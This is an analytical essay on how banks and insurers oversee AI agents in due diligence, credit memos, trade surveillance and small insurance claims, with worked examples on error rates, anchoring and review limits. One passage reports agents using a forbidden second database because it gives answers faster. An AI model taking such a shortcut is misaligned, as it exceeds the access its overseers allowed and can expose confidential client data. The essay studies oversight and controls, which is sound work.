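The reviewer in the earlier invented vendor assessment missed a note on page 22 of a test report that she had and could have read. Mrs Chan's reviewer could read the whole file twice and still miss the judgment, because it isn't there. Her detection rate *d* for this kind of error, in the formula for the final error rate, is close to zero, and the override rate won't reveal the problem.

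People who research by hand also miss things, and an agent that reads Chinese may well find more than a manager who doesn't. But a manager who did the search herself knows that she never looked at provincial courts, while someone reviewing the agent's report won't know what it skipped unless the report lists where the agent looked.

Ondrus warned that agents can confuse people with similar names or draw wrong conclusions from fragments of data. If the agent attributes another woman's fraud conviction to Mrs Chan, the reviewer will see the conviction and can check the date of birth. But the reviewer won't know there is anything to check if the agent wrongly attributes Mrs Chan's own conviction to someone else and leaves it out.

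He also pointed out that the wealthiest clients are often the hardest to find online, so a lack of information could give a bank false security. The size of this effect depends on how good the search is. Suppose 2% of applicants have something serious in their past, and the agent finds it in 80% of those cases and never raises a false alarm. Among applicants with a clean search, about 0.4% still have a hidden problem, so the search has removed most of the risk. If the agent finds only 20% of the problems because the applicants keep out of public view, the figure is 1.6%, hardly better than the original 2%, but a reviewer would see the same clean report.

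The gap flags at both banks catch only some omissions. An agent that checks for a tax record for every year can flag a missing one for 2010, but it has no basis for flagging a missing court judgment that nobody has mentioned.

### Ways to find omissions

A bank could have a researcher investigate a random sample of clients from scratch, without seeing the agent's findings. Suppose the agent finds 40 relevant facts about these clients and the researcher finds 30, with 24 facts on both lists. The agent found 80% of the researcher's facts. If the searches are independent, it also found about 80% of all the relevant facts, so there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so both searches probably missed about four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the agent and the researcher rely on the same databases, they will tend to miss the same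 facts, and the estimate will be too low.

A required source list works on every file. The bank specifies which company registers, courts and languages a search must cover for each type of client, and the agent records every query and its result, even when it finds nothing. If the list included the provincial courts, Mrs Chan's reviewer could then see that the search had left them out.

For high-risk clients, the bank could also run a second search, using a different tool and other spellings of the name, with help from a person who knows the country. This costs too much to do for everyone. If the bank rates risk by what the first search found, Mrs Chan looks safe and never gets a second search. The bank should instead decide who gets one from facts it knows before the first search, such as the client's home country, industry and any public office.

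The checks OCBC reports mainly examine what its systems have written. In an earlier article on SOWA, The Straits Times (2025) described a central guardrail system that monitors the accuracy and consistency of OCBC's AI models and looks for made-up content. HELIOS adds the checking agent, which is the closest thing to a second search that OCBC describes, but it would only be one if it looked for new information instead of just verifying what the other agents found. OCBC also has an internal team review each case after the relationship manager, but both may be reading the same report.

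Deutsche Bank limits its agent to approved sources, which keeps unreliable websites out of the file but doesn't require the agent to search every approved source for every client. The bank can also monitor its agents through its ADA platform, and a log of their searches would be useful there. Neither bank reports using blind samples, a list of sources that every search must cover, or a separate second search for high-risk clients.

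### Trade surveillance

Reviewers face the same problem when an agent looks for trader misconduct. Deutsche Bank is working with Google Cloud on a language model that spots anomalies in orders, trades and market moves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* (2026). The system passes what it flags to a compliance officer, who can investigate. PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank and Google Build AI Agents to Patrol Trading* adds that the bank also plans to monitor traders' and salespeople's communications, for instance to catch someone forwarding confidential information to a personal email address.

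Older surveillance systems rely largely on keywords and preset rules. If a rule flags every order above a certain size, an officer knows that it misses smaller ones. Newer systems look for patterns and may catch schemes that no rule covers, but it is harder for an officer to know what they miss.

Suppose traders place a million orders, 10 of them abusive, and the system flags 200, including six of the abusive ones. The officers investigate all 200, confirm the six and dismiss 194 false alarms. They now know that 97% of the alerts were false, but they can't tell whether the system missed four abusive orders or 40.

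False alarms are therefore a tempting but incomplete measure of progress. PYMNTS reports that bank executives think a shared surveillance model, like the one Nomura is considering with another bank, could cut false alarms by as much as 40%. In the example, a stricter setting that flags only 120 orders, four of them abusive, also cuts false alarms by 40%. It gives the officers less to read but misses two more abusive orders.

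Checking a random sample of orders that the system did not flag would rarely find missed misconduct, because misconduct is uncommon. If the system missed four cases among a million orders, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of including one. A bank would learn more by running the system on old trading data that contains proven misconduct and counting how many cases it flags, although this only tests for kinds of misconduct that somebody has already caught.

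## Corporate credit memos and lending decisions

To decide whether to lend to a company, a bank has to forecast what the company will earn over the next several years, and two competent bankers with the same documents may disagree. A check on a client's wealth is different because it concerns past events, which a thorough enough search could in principle settle.

### How a bank decides on a corporate loan

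Suppose a company that makes bakery ovens asks its bank for a five-year loan of €4 million to build a second factory. The bank's relationship manager reads the company's accounts, visits the site and writes a credit memo, the document that requests approval for the loan. In it, the manager explains what the money is for, analyses the company's finances and competitors, forecasts whether the company can keep up the payments, and recommends an amount and terms.

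The memo goes to a credit officer in the bank's risk department, who is independent of the relationship manager. This matters because the manager's job is to win business, which gives her a reason to judge the company favorably. The officer questions the memo, may ask for more collateral or a smaller loan, and then approves or rejects the request.

Her authority usually depends on risk as well as amount. She might be able to approve €5 million for a company with a strong credit rating but only €1 million for one with a weak rating. If the oven maker's rating is weak, she has to escalate its request to a more senior officer or a committee.

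Banks often summarise the risk of a loan as an expected loss:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount outstanding

If the oven maker has a 2% chance of defaulting in the first year and the bank would lose 40% of the €4 million, the expected loss for that year is €32,000. Suppose the bank earns a margin of 2% (the interest it charges minus its funding cost), or €80,000 a year. The margin covers the expected loss, but a default would cost €1.6 million, or 20 years of margin. Wrongly rejecting the loan would cost the bank at most five years of margin, or €400,000.

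### DBS's memo agents

DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank by assets, now uses AI agents to write first drafts of credit memos. On 19 August 2026 it announced a rollout to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers worldwide, after a pilot with 150 staff. The system covers large and mid-sized corporate clients, according to The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit, Ant scales FX forecasting*.

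finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* describes specialised agents that perform more than 70 tasks to produce a draft from annual reports, industry research and internal records. The agents take over work that could take a relationship manager days, as Nimish Panchmatia, DBS's chief data and transformation officer, explained in Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*. The manager might have to read a 120-page annual report and a sustainability report of about the same length, then work through the client's financials and an analysis of its industry.

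Panchmatia said the draft is not ready for approval. The relationship manager questions it through a chat interface, where she can ask the system to justify its conclusions and produce evidence. The credit manager then reviews the draft and makes the final decision, according to The Business Times.

The chat is most useful to a manager who already suspects a problem. If she asks why the draft expects the oven maker's sales to grow, she will probably get a fluent answer with sources, because a language model can produce plausible reasons even for a wrong conclusion. She might learn more by asking for the most likely ways the company could fail to repay.

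DBS says that credit memos and related work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it aims to cut the time spent on them by at least 30%, but finews.asia reports no measured saving from the pilot. In a 40-hour week, a 30% cut would save about five hours for a manager who spends 40% of her time on this work, and about two and a half hours for one who spends 20%.

Both relationship managers and credit risk managers can use the agents for further research. If the agents miss a new competitor that sells cheaper ovens, and the credit officer asks the same agents whether the market has changed, they may well repeat the omission. Her review would then still depend on the system that drafted the memo, even though she is independent of the relationship manager.

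### Why DBS limits its agents

A long chain of agents can go wrong at many points. If each of 70 tasks has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 70 are right is 0.99^70, or about 49%. Many errors would be harmless, such as a wrong date in the company's history, but a wrong debt figure would affect every ratio that later agents calculate from it.

Panchmatia said failures become harder to trace as a chain handles more tasks. DBS therefore limits the number of steps in each chain and applies checks between stages, so it has a chance to correct the debt figure before other agents use it.

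He also worries that agents will take the easiest route to a result even when it is the wrong one. In his example, an agent can access two databases and has been told to use only one, but discovers that using both gets an answer faster. He said this had happened elsewhere in the industry but not at DBS. In a credit memo, the second database might hold confidential loan files on the oven maker's competitors. DBS flags unexpected behaviour and halts the process for review.

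Panchmatia roughly estimated that agents' capabilities are advancing five times as fast as the means of governing them, and said DBS needs to close that gap before it lets agents act autonomously. DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, has sounded more eager. In another Computer Weekly article, she foresaw a move from AI as a copilot to AI "operating on autopilot". The two positions are compatible if DBS waits for better controls before making that move.

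DBS has abandoned an AI tool over its accuracy before. Tan told The Business Times that a 2014 experiment using IBM's Watson to generate wealth management advice did not work out and reached only about 80% accuracy. The coverage of the memo agents gives no accuracy figure, and accuracy is harder to define for a memo. The bank can check whether the agents copied last year's revenue correctly, but it can't check their revenue forecast for 2029 until that year's results are available.

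### What Deutsche Bank's agents draft

Marcus Chromik, Deutsche Bank's chief risk officer, described a similar division of work in an interview in McKinsey's *The future is agentic*. He said agents can support basically any part of a credit review that requires drafting. The bank first considered them for the parts of the memo that analyze a company's finances and assess its business model risk. For the oven maker, the financial analysis would cover profits, cash flow and debts, and the business model assessment would cover what could stop bakeries from buying its ovens.

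Credit officers can then spend their time, he said, "in those places where their judgment really matters". He did not list those places, but they presumably include deciding whether to trust the company's forecast and whether the loan's terms protect the bank. But officers also use judgement in choosing what to put in the analysis, and an agent that drafts it makes many of those choices first.

Chromik also said that the drafts are more consistent and that controls built into the drafting give early signs of problems. In McKinsey's description of how such controls can work, one layer of agents reads the reports, calculates ratios and drafts the text. A second layer checks each step for missing data, faulty logic and breaches of credit policy, and a third combines the results into one draft. A credit officer then validates and finalises the draft.

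McKinsey reports that a system of this kind halved the time one unnamed financial institution needed for financial risk analyses. The officer still has to review and edit each draft before it becomes final. The figure appears in the same article as Chromik's interview, but McKinsey does not attribute it to Deutsche Bank. McKinsey advises banks on these projects, so it has an interest in reporting good results.

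### Loan decisions in minutes

Chromik gave that interview before Deutsche Bank's faster lending project went live in the summer of 2026. Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, the bank's technology chief, told Reuters in October that AI was cutting some lending decisions for smaller companies from weeks to minutes. For multinational corporations, some decisions now take weeks instead of months.

In Reuters' more cautious German report on the interview, Sims and Ersen describe the cut from months to weeks for multinationals as one of Deverdun's goals, and say only that the project has started. The English report presents the faster decisions as something AI is already achieving. Neither report gives the number of loans, their size or the point from which the bank measures the time taken. The figures are therefore best read as the bank's own claim about some loans, and possibly in part as a target.

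Neither report mentions whether a person approves each of the fast decisions. Deutsche Bank has said that trained assessors make the final decisions on vendors, but that statement doesn't cover lending. The bank's 2024 principle that a human approves what language models generate, reported in Mint's *GenAI will transform banking with focused customer experiences*, would cover a drafted memo but might not cover an approval that comes from a fixed rule or a statistical score.

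The time itself gives a clue. A decision that used to take three weeks may have involved only ten hours of work, with the file waiting in somebody's queue for the rest. Agents can shorten the work, but a decision within minutes also requires the waiting to disappear. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from a file's arrival to the decision is:

average time = review time ÷ (1 − share of the day the officer is busy)

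If a review takes 10 minutes and a single officer is busy for 90% of her day, a file takes 100 minutes on average, including the wait. To cut that to 20 minutes, she would have to be idle for half the day. A team that shares one queue could do better, but the bank would still need officers with time to spare. The bank could more easily reach decisions in minutes by approving loans without individual review.

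Deverdun's figure might also cover only the agents' part of the work, with human approval afterwards. The new times for multinationals don't raise the same doubt, because they are measured in weeks, which gives a credit officer plenty of time to examine the file.

### What a reviewer can check in ten minutes

If an officer approves each fast loan, her review can't take longer than the whole decision. In ten minutes she could read a summary, look at the points the agents flagged and compare a few numbers with the accounts, but she could not build her own forecast for the company.

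This makes her vulnerable to anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later estimates towards it. Suppose the oven maker's loan payments are €1 million a year and it now has €1.15 million a year in cash to cover them. The bank's policy requires this cash to be at least 1.25 times the payments by the third year. The draft assumes the cash will grow by 6% a year.

The officer knows that supermarkets are closing their in-store bakeries. If she had built the forecast herself, she would have assumed growth of 2%. But she sees a forecast of 6% first, thinks it looks high, and cuts it to 4%.

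| Growth assumption | Source | Cash in year three | Cash ÷ payments | Meets the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | The agents' draft | €1.37 million | 1.37 | Yes |
| 4% | The officer's correction | €1.29 million | 1.29 | Yes |
| 2% | The officer's forecast without a draft | €1.22 million | 1.22 | No |

The officer corrects a figure in the draft, but her correction is anchored to the original figure, and the bank approves a loan that she would have rejected if she had worked without the draft. The bank's records show that she changed the draft, so the case counts towards the override rate as evidence of active review.

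A draft written by a person can also anchor a credit reviewer, and relationship managers have a motive to write optimistic ones. But the reviewer may know that one manager is always too hopeful and discount his forecasts. She would need longer to learn how a new AI system tends to err, and its errors could change with the next model. An agent without a sales target could, however, produce a less optimistic forecast than the manager would.

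The bank could ask the officer to write down her own growth estimate before she opens the draft. This might take five minutes if she knows the industry, and if her figure were far from the draft's, she would know where to look. Researchers have run experiments on how people override a model's lending advice, but neither DBS nor Deutsche Bank has reported testing its credit officers for anchoring.

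### Approving a policy instead of a loan

As lenders spend less time on each loan, they make the most important decisions earlier, when they choose which companies qualify for a fast decision, what data the agents use and how strong a company's finances must be. For instance, a policy might approve any loan of up to €500,000 to a company with three years of audited accounts and 1.5 times the cash it needs for its payments. Once a committee has approved this policy, it determines the outcome for most applicants.

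Banks have long used a score and a cut-off to decide most applications for credit cards and small personal loans. Those loans are small and similar to one another, and EU law has special rules for credit decisions about individuals. Agents could extend the method to companies because they can read documents that could not be included in a score, such as leases or the notes to accounts.

McKinsey recommends varying the level of automation with a loan's complexity and risk. Agentic systems would make instant decisions on simpler, lower-risk loans. In moderately complex cases, they would prepare the analysis and a credit officer would step in selectively. The most complex and riskiest loans would stay mostly manual.

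Under an automatic policy, a human approves the lending rule rather than each loan, so individual decisions have at most a human on the loop. A bank might still require an officer to sign off on every loan, but if she has only a few minutes for each and almost always agrees, the policy still determines most decisions.

Limits on each loan don't limit the total. If a policy lets through 1,000 loans of €400,000, the bank has committed €400 million, far more than a single credit officer could approve. Because larger commitments need more senior approval, a senior committee should approve the policy, even though each loan is small. The 1,000 small loans are safer than one large one because they won't all default together, as long as the bank hasn't made the same mistake on all of them.

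### The case for approving policies

Two credit officers may treat the same company differently, and the same officer may be stricter on some days than on others. A policy treats similar applicants alike, provided the agents read their documents consistently. The bank can also test the policy on loans from ten years ago and count how many of the loans it would have approved later defaulted. Testing an officer's judgement this way is harder because she may remember what happened to the companies.

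Speed matters to borrowers as well as the bank. For example, a bakery that needs a new oven before Christmas gains little from a careful review if the loan is approved in January.

The strongest argument for fast decisions on easy loans is that they leave more attention for hard ones. Suppose a loan officer works 1,600 hours a year and spends two hours on each of 360 easy loans and 22 hours on each of 40 hard ones. If each easy loan took her 10 minutes, she would have 38.5 hours for each hard one. The extra time could well prevent larger losses than the shorter reviews cause, since hard loans are often the biggest.

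DBS expects a similar shift. According to finews.asia, it wants credit risk managers to focus more on portfolio strategy, risk calibration and emerging risks, all of which concern many loans at once.

This argument depends on sorting the loans correctly. Deverdun described the smaller companies as less complicated in their set-up and legal structure, which explains why their files take less work but doesn't make them safe. The oven maker could have one owner, one factory and one customer who buys 80% of its ovens. That structure is simple, but the company could fail within months of losing that customer. McKinsey's three groups don't have an obvious place for a company that is both simple and risky, and a bank that sorts by complexity alone would give the oven maker a fast decision.

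### The case against

When many loan officers decide separately, their mistakes partly cancel out, since one may be too hard on restaurants and another too easy. A single system can make the same mistake on every restaurant.

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a year and has a 5% chance of misjudging each one. If the errors are independent, it misjudges about 50 loans a year, and between about 36 and 64 in 19 years out of 20. If the errors are completely shared, it misjudges all 1,000 loans in one year out of 20 and none in the other years. The average is 50 a year in both cases, but a bank can plan for the first pattern, while the second could threaten its survival. Real errors would fall in between, and one mistake might affect all the restaurants or all the companies with a certain kind of lease.

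The bank can correct a shared error everywhere once somebody finds it, but finding it may take years, because a company can keep up its payments for a long time before it fails. If a bad policy approves 100 loans a month and the first defaults appear after 18 months, the bank will have made 1,800 loans under it by then. If the policy instead rejects good companies, they borrow elsewhere and the mistake never shows up in the bank's losses.

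Staff may also lose the skill to notice errors. Junior bankers learn which assumptions to distrust by building many forecasts and later seeing some of them fail, and they may not learn this if they only edit drafts. The damage would appear slowly, as officers who learned by building forecasts retire and less experienced reviewers replace them.

Both banks are trying to preserve what experienced staff know. Tan encourages DBS's veterans to record their knowledge so that younger colleagues can learn from past mistakes. The bank planned to hire 500 young people in Singapore in 2026 as management associates, interns and trainees. Chromik said Deutsche Bank's system captures insights from experienced credit officers, and he wants the whole organisation to learn enough about agents to see their flaws. But these records come from people who learned by doing the analysis, and reading them may not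 teach the same skill. Juniors may instead learn faster with agents, because they will see many more companies in a year.

A bank could have junior staff write every tenth memo without the agents' help. The staff would keep practising, and the bank could compare their forecasts with the agents' on the same companies. The comparison would reveal some shared errors long before the first defaults.

Fast policies are easiest to justify when loans are small, similar and numerous enough for a bank to test the policies against past results. They are much harder to justify for a €4 million loan to an oven maker, because the bank may have few comparable loans to learn from and one default wipes out years of profit.

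### ADA

Once a policy makes most of the decisions, somebody has to watch what it approves and be able to stop it. Deutsche Bank could do part of this with ADA, the platform on which it monitors and controls its agents. Deverdun told Reuters that the bank also develops agents on ADA and can use it to switch between AI models as the technology changes.

Little else about ADA is public. Reuters doesn't report whether the lending project runs on it. Deutsche Bank's job advertisement for a *Lead AI Engineer (f/m/x)* describes engineers building agents for complex, multi-step work on a centralised AI platform with validation and guardrails. The platform may be ADA, but the advertisement doesn't name it.

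DBS calls its equivalent a control plane and has described it in more detail. Every agent in the bank's registry has a number and identification details, and the control plane enforces policies, traces what agents do, evaluates them and includes kill switches. DBS also separates the agents that employees build for themselves from those that touch its production systems. Employees gained the ability to build personal agents in late 2025 and created 10,000 within months, so a bank without this separation could quickly lose track of which agents affect customers.

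For lending, the bank would need to monitor groups of loans as well as single agents. Approvals for restaurant loans could triple in a month even if every agent worked as designed. A platform could count approvals by industry, region and risk rating, and halt the fast decisions when a total passes a set limit. Neither bank has described a control like this for its loans.

Being able to switch models protects Deutsche Bank from depending on one supplier, but it also creates work for the people who approve lending policies. A new model may read the same lease differently, so a company that just missed the cut-off last week could pass this week under the same policy. The bank would have to rerun its tests on past loans after each switch to check whether the policy still selects the companies its committee meant to approve.

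## Small insurance claims at Allianz and the use of a monetary limit

Allianz, a German insurer with about 97 million customers, uses AI agents on claims for spoiled food in Australia, in a system called Project Nemo. An insurer that wrongly pays an A$250 claim loses far less than a bank does when a €4 million loan goes bad. The risk comes mostly from the number of such claims.

These claims arrive in bursts. When a storm cuts the power, thousands of fridges warm up on the same day, while claims staff are busy with damaged roofs. *Catastrophe claims backlog exposes limits of Australia's AI push* (Libatique, 2026) reports that one storm and hail event in 2025 led to 92,700 claims and A$2.03 billion in losses, or about A$21,900 per claim. By May 2026, more than six months later, insurers had closed only 60.2% of them. Slow claim handling was the most common complaint in 2025 to the Australian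 Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

### Project Nemo

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imagined customer called Laura, whose home in Adelaide loses power for 20 hours. She files a claim online for A$250 of food, and seven agents work on it:

- The planner agent starts the workflow.
- The cyber agent oversees it to keep her data secure.
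- The coverage agent checks that her policy covers food spoiled in severe weather.
- The weather agent looks for a weather event that matches her claim.
- The fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
- The payout agent works out the amount and reports it to the planner.
- The audit agent reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions for a claims professional.

The file reaches the claims professional less than five minutes after Laura submits it. The professional decides whether to pay, and Laura can have her money within hours. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," said Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services.

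The professional has little to check beyond the file. In its general advice on *Extreme weather claims*, Allianz Australia tells customers to photograph the damage and then clear damaged items away, so Laura may already have thrown out the food. The weather agent can confirm that a storm hit Adelaide, but that doesn't show that Laura lost power. The electricity company's outage records would be better evidence, though Allianz doesn't mention using them.

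Allianz describes A$500 as the threshold for these claims. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, customers ask for no more than that in 95% of cases. Allianz doesn't explain how it handles the other 5%. The limit determines which claims get the fast treatment, but a human still decides on every payout. If Allianz stopped reviewing payouts below A$500, the limit would become an approval threshold.

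Allianz already pays some other claims without individual approval. In 2025 it fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims. The company says all its AI has a "human in the loop", which it defines as people monitoring a system and being able to intervene or correct its results. This definition is broad enough to include a human on the loop, who monitors the system but doesn't approve each decision. The automated pet claims have at most that level of oversight. Nemo meets the stricter meaning of "human in the loop" because a person must approve every payment.

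### The time saved and the plans for expansion

Allianz reports that Nemo cut the time to process and settle a claim by 80%. It gave the original time as "four days or more" in November 2025 and as around seven days in March 2026. A cut to one day would save 75% of four days and 86% of seven, so 80% is plausible for either. Allianz Australia (2026) was more cautious when it announced an innovation award for the system, saying Nemo had the "potential to reduce" average times by around 80%. All these figures come from the company, and none measures how often Nemo recommends a wrong payment.

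The agents now account for very little of the remaining time. If Laura waits ten hours for her money, they use less than 1% of that time, and the rest is taken up by waiting for a person and making the payment. Allianz could therefore save much more time only by shortening or removing the human step. AFCA may add to the pressure to do so. According to Mondaq's *AFCA'S New Approach To General Insurance Claims Handling*, AFCA's August 2026 guidance means it may expect earlier decisions as insurers use more AI on simple claims.

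Allianz has said since 2025 that it is exploring agents for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage. Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* adds that the company wanted to take the technology to other countries. But in March 2026, Allianz's list of its main AI applications still included the seven agents only under Australian food claims, and in April the Australian business described the system as a pilot. In January 2026, Allianz announced a partnership with the AI developer Anthropic that includes agents for motor and health claims, with people taking over sensitive or complex cases. This partnership is the closest to an expansion in 2026, but Allianz did not present its agents as part of Nemo.

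Results from another Allianz business suggest what to expect if agents take on more varied claims. Allianz Partners, which sells travel insurance, says its average claim time has fallen from 19 days to four since it began using AI, and that it processes 71% of claims within 12 hours, according to Travel Weekly's *AI is shortening Allianz's insurance claims process*. If both figures measure the same thing, the other 29% take more than 12 days on average, so customers with difficult claims may wait much longer than the overall average.

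### What the limit caps

Suppose an insurer goes further than Nemo and lets its agents pay claims of up to A$500 without review. It receives 10,000 claims a year and wrongly pays 2% of them. The most it can lose is:

number of claims × share wrongly paid × limit = 10,000 × 2% × A$500 = A$100,000

The actual loss would be lower because many claims are for less than A$500. If the average wrong payment were A$250, the insurer would lose A$50,000.

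The limit controls the size of each payment, but not the number of claims or the share that are wrongly paid. In a year of bad storms, the insurer might receive 20,000 claims and wrongly pay 5% of them, perhaps because customers describe their losses in a hurry. It could lose up to A$500,000 even if every payment was within the limit. To cap the total loss, it would also have to limit the number of payments or find errors quickly enough to stop them.

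### When a review pays for itself

A lower limit reduces the possible loss but sends more claims to staff, whose time costs money. The insurer can work out the amount above which a review saves more than it costs. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *p* the chance that a payment is wrong and *d* the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches. Suppose the insurer loses the whole amount *A* when a payment is wrong and can't recover it.

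A review prevents a loss only if the payment is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability *pd*. On average, it therefore saves *pdA*. It is worth its cost when *pdA* is greater than *c*, so the break-even amount is:

*A* = *c* ÷ (*pd*)

With *c* = A$20, *p* = 4% and *d* = 80%, this gives 20 ÷ 0.032, or A$625. Reviewing 100 claims of A$625 each would cost A$2,000. Four would be wrong, and the reviewer would catch 3.2 of them on average, saving the same amount.

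The break-even amount rises as the agents improve:

| Share of payments that are wrong, *p* | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| 8% | A$313 |
| 4% | A$625 |
| 2% | A$1,250 |
| 1% | A$2,500 |

Each time the error rate halves, the insurer can double the limit. The average loss on a claim at the limit doesn't change, because *p* × *c* ÷ (*pd*) is always *c* ÷ *d*, or A$25 here. But errors become rarer and larger, and by the last row a single mistake can cost A$2,500. The insurer also needs evidence that the 1% applies to claims of that size. If it measured the rate on spoiled-food claims, it knows little about how the agents would handle an A$2,400 claim for a damaged fence.

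A less careful reviewer also raises the break-even amount. If *p* is 1% and the reviewer catches only 40% of errors, perhaps because errors are so rare, the break-even amount is A$5,000. An insurer following the formula would then review fewer claims, although it might do better to improve its reviews.

On these invented figures, Allianz would lose money by reviewing Laura's claim, because the review would cost A$20 and save only A$8 on average. But the audit agent's summary could make a review much cheaper. If the professional needs only two minutes, at A$60 an hour, the cost falls to A$2. Review then pays for itself on any claim above A$62.50, provided the professional still catches 80% of errors. If the professional catches only 20% of errors in that time, the break-even amount is A$250, the size of Laura's claim.

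### Claims split to stay under the limit

A customer who knows the limit can choose the size of a claim, which the calculation treats as given. Suppose a family loses A$900 of food. They claim A$450 for the food in the fridge on Monday and A$450 for the food in the freezer on Thursday, and the agents pay both claims without review. The family may not be dishonest, since they might not have opened the freezer until after the first claim.

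A fraudster can do the same thing on a larger scale by taking out 40 policies in different names and claiming A$480 on each, for a total of A$19,200. A reviewer who saw all 40 claims together would probably notice that they used similar photos, but nobody has to review claims below the limit.

The usual answer is a cumulative limit, which caps the total that the agents can pay over a period. If the insurer allows A$500 per household for each storm, the family's second claim goes to a person. The fraudster's policies appear to belong to 40 households, so the insurer would also need a cumulative limit on each bank account that receives payments. Some honest customers will reach these limits after a second power cut, but they only have to wait for a review.

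Insurers can also look for an unusual number of claims just under the limit. This pattern doesn't prove dishonesty, because a policy that covers at most A$500 of food would produce it among honest customers too.

Allianz has not reported a cumulative limit for Nemo. Customers gain less by splitting a claim in this system, because a person decides on each part. But reviewers could still approve both parts if whoever handles the second has not seen the first and the fraud agent does not connect them.

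### One fault repeated across many claims

A 2% error rate can come from scattered mistakes, such as misread receipts and wrong dates, or from an agent making the same mistake on every claim of a certain kind, much as a lending system could misjudge every restaurant.

Suppose an insurer's basic home policy excludes spoiled food, but the coverage agent misreads the exclusion and treats the food as covered. After a storm, the agents pay 2,000 food claims a day without review. If 15% come from customers with the basic policy and the average claim is A$300, the insurer wrongly pays A$90,000 a day. After ten days it has lost A$900,000, nine times the annual maximum in the first example.

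Fast payment increases the loss from such a fault. When claims took a week to pay, an insurer that found the fault on the third day could still stop nearly all the wrong payments. If claims are paid within hours, most of the wrong payments from those three days have already gone out.

Random audits can find a fault like this quickly. If staff check 50 of the 2,000 claims each day, about seven or eight will have it. At A$20 a check, the audit costs A$1,000 a day, while reviewing all the claims would cost A$40,000. The audit works only if staff read the policy itself, because the agents' summary will repeat the mistake. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 could go undetected for weeks, though it costs much less per day.

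Once an insurer stops reviewing small claims, it also needs audits to estimate its error rate. Suppose it audits 500 of its 10,000 claims in a year and finds eight wrong payments. If auditors catch 80% of errors, the sample probably contained about ten, so *p* is about 2%. The insurer can then use this estimate to recalculate the limit.

A cumulative limit on all payments after a storm would also stop the loss from growing, but a severe storm produces many valid claims too, so the limit might halt payments when customers most need them. Narrower limits would work better. The basic policy should produce no food payments, so a limit of even ten food payments under that policy would expose the fault on the first morning.

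A human approves every claim in Nemo, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an error. If the summary wrongly lists spoiled food as covered by the policy, a professional who has two minutes for each of 300 claims a day may well believe it every time. The reviewer might catch 80% of errors overall but almost none of this kind.

Allianz says that, under a group-wide commitment, staff check samples of its AI systems' outputs. It mentions regular checks for German pet claims but gives no sampling rate for Nemo. For the food claims, it reports management dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual outcomes to catch deviations early. But if "outcome" means the claims professional's decision, a fault that professionals routinely approve won't appear as a deviation.

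Suncorp, a rival Australian insurer, plans to monitor its agents more directly. iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* reported in June 2026 that records of each agent's actions will go to a central platform in real time. These records could show a sudden rise in payments under one type of policy, if someone checks for it.

### Valid claims that the insurer refuses

The break-even formula counts only money the insurer wrongly pays out. If the agents wrongly refuse Laura's claim, she loses A$250, which appears in the insurer's accounts as a saving. An insurer that chose its agents by this measure alone might prefer ones that refuse too many claims.

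The insurer can correct the formula by counting the customer's loss as its own. Let *q* be the share of refusals that are wrong. Reviewing a refusal is then worthwhile when the claim exceeds *c* ÷ (*qd*). If 10% of refusals are wrong, and *c* and *d* are still A$20 and 80%, the break-even amount is A$250. If most claims are valid, refusals are probably wrong more often than payments, which is one reason to review refusals even when the insurer pays small claims automatically.

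Reviewing every refusal is also fairly cheap. If the agents refuse 5% of 10,000 claims a year, reviewing those 500 refusals costs A$10,000, compared with A$200,000 for reviewing all the claims.

A wrong refusal can also cost the insurer more than the claim. Mondaq reports that AFCA can award up to A$6,300 for non-financial loss, such as unusual inconvenience, when an insurer handles a claim unreasonably. The policy's cap doesn't limit compensation for financial losses caused by the insurer's handling. An award near the maximum seems unlikely for a fridge of food, and many customers won't complain over A$250. The insurer's complaint costs will therefore understate the harm to its customers.

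Allianz reports a safeguard of this kind for Nemo. Potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, and the company trains employees to challenge the AI's recommendations. Across the group, a human takes over whenever a customer complains. When Allianz's American travel insurance business introduced AI that could pay certain claims automatically in 2024, it stated in a press release carried by Travel Professional News that "only humans deny claims", and only after a full review of the file.

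Allianz doesn't say whether Nemo treats a reduced payment as a potential rejection. If the payout agent values Laura's food at A$150, the system may record her claim as approved, although the insurer has refused A$100 of it. A rule that covers only outright rejections would miss this. An insurer could address the problem by sending every reduction above a small amount to the same experienced staff.

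## BNY's digital employees and the approval of their work

A bank can't put a monetary limit on software fixes as it could on claims for spoiled food, because a fix has no claim amount, so it needs another way to limit agents that write software. BNY, the American bank formerly known as Bank of New York Mellon, gives each agent its own login and a human manager, and calls the agent a digital employee. The bank mostly serves other financial firms, for which it holds about $59 trillion in assets.

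*Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (Bousquette, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, described dozens of these agents at BNY in June 2025. The first two types repaired flaws in code and validated payment instructions. The bank had more than 100 digital employees by October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), and roughly 140 by April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026). Microsoft's May 2026 case study, *The making of a frontier firm*, also gives nearly 140, and PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) still relied on that case study in October 2026.

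In March 2026 a BNY executive put the number of digital employees at 160, according to The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices*. The bank can run a few dozen copies of one type, and Microsoft describes each digital employee as a "super agent" built from several agents. The number of digital employees is therefore a poor measure of how much work they do or how much of it people have to check.

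### Repairing software

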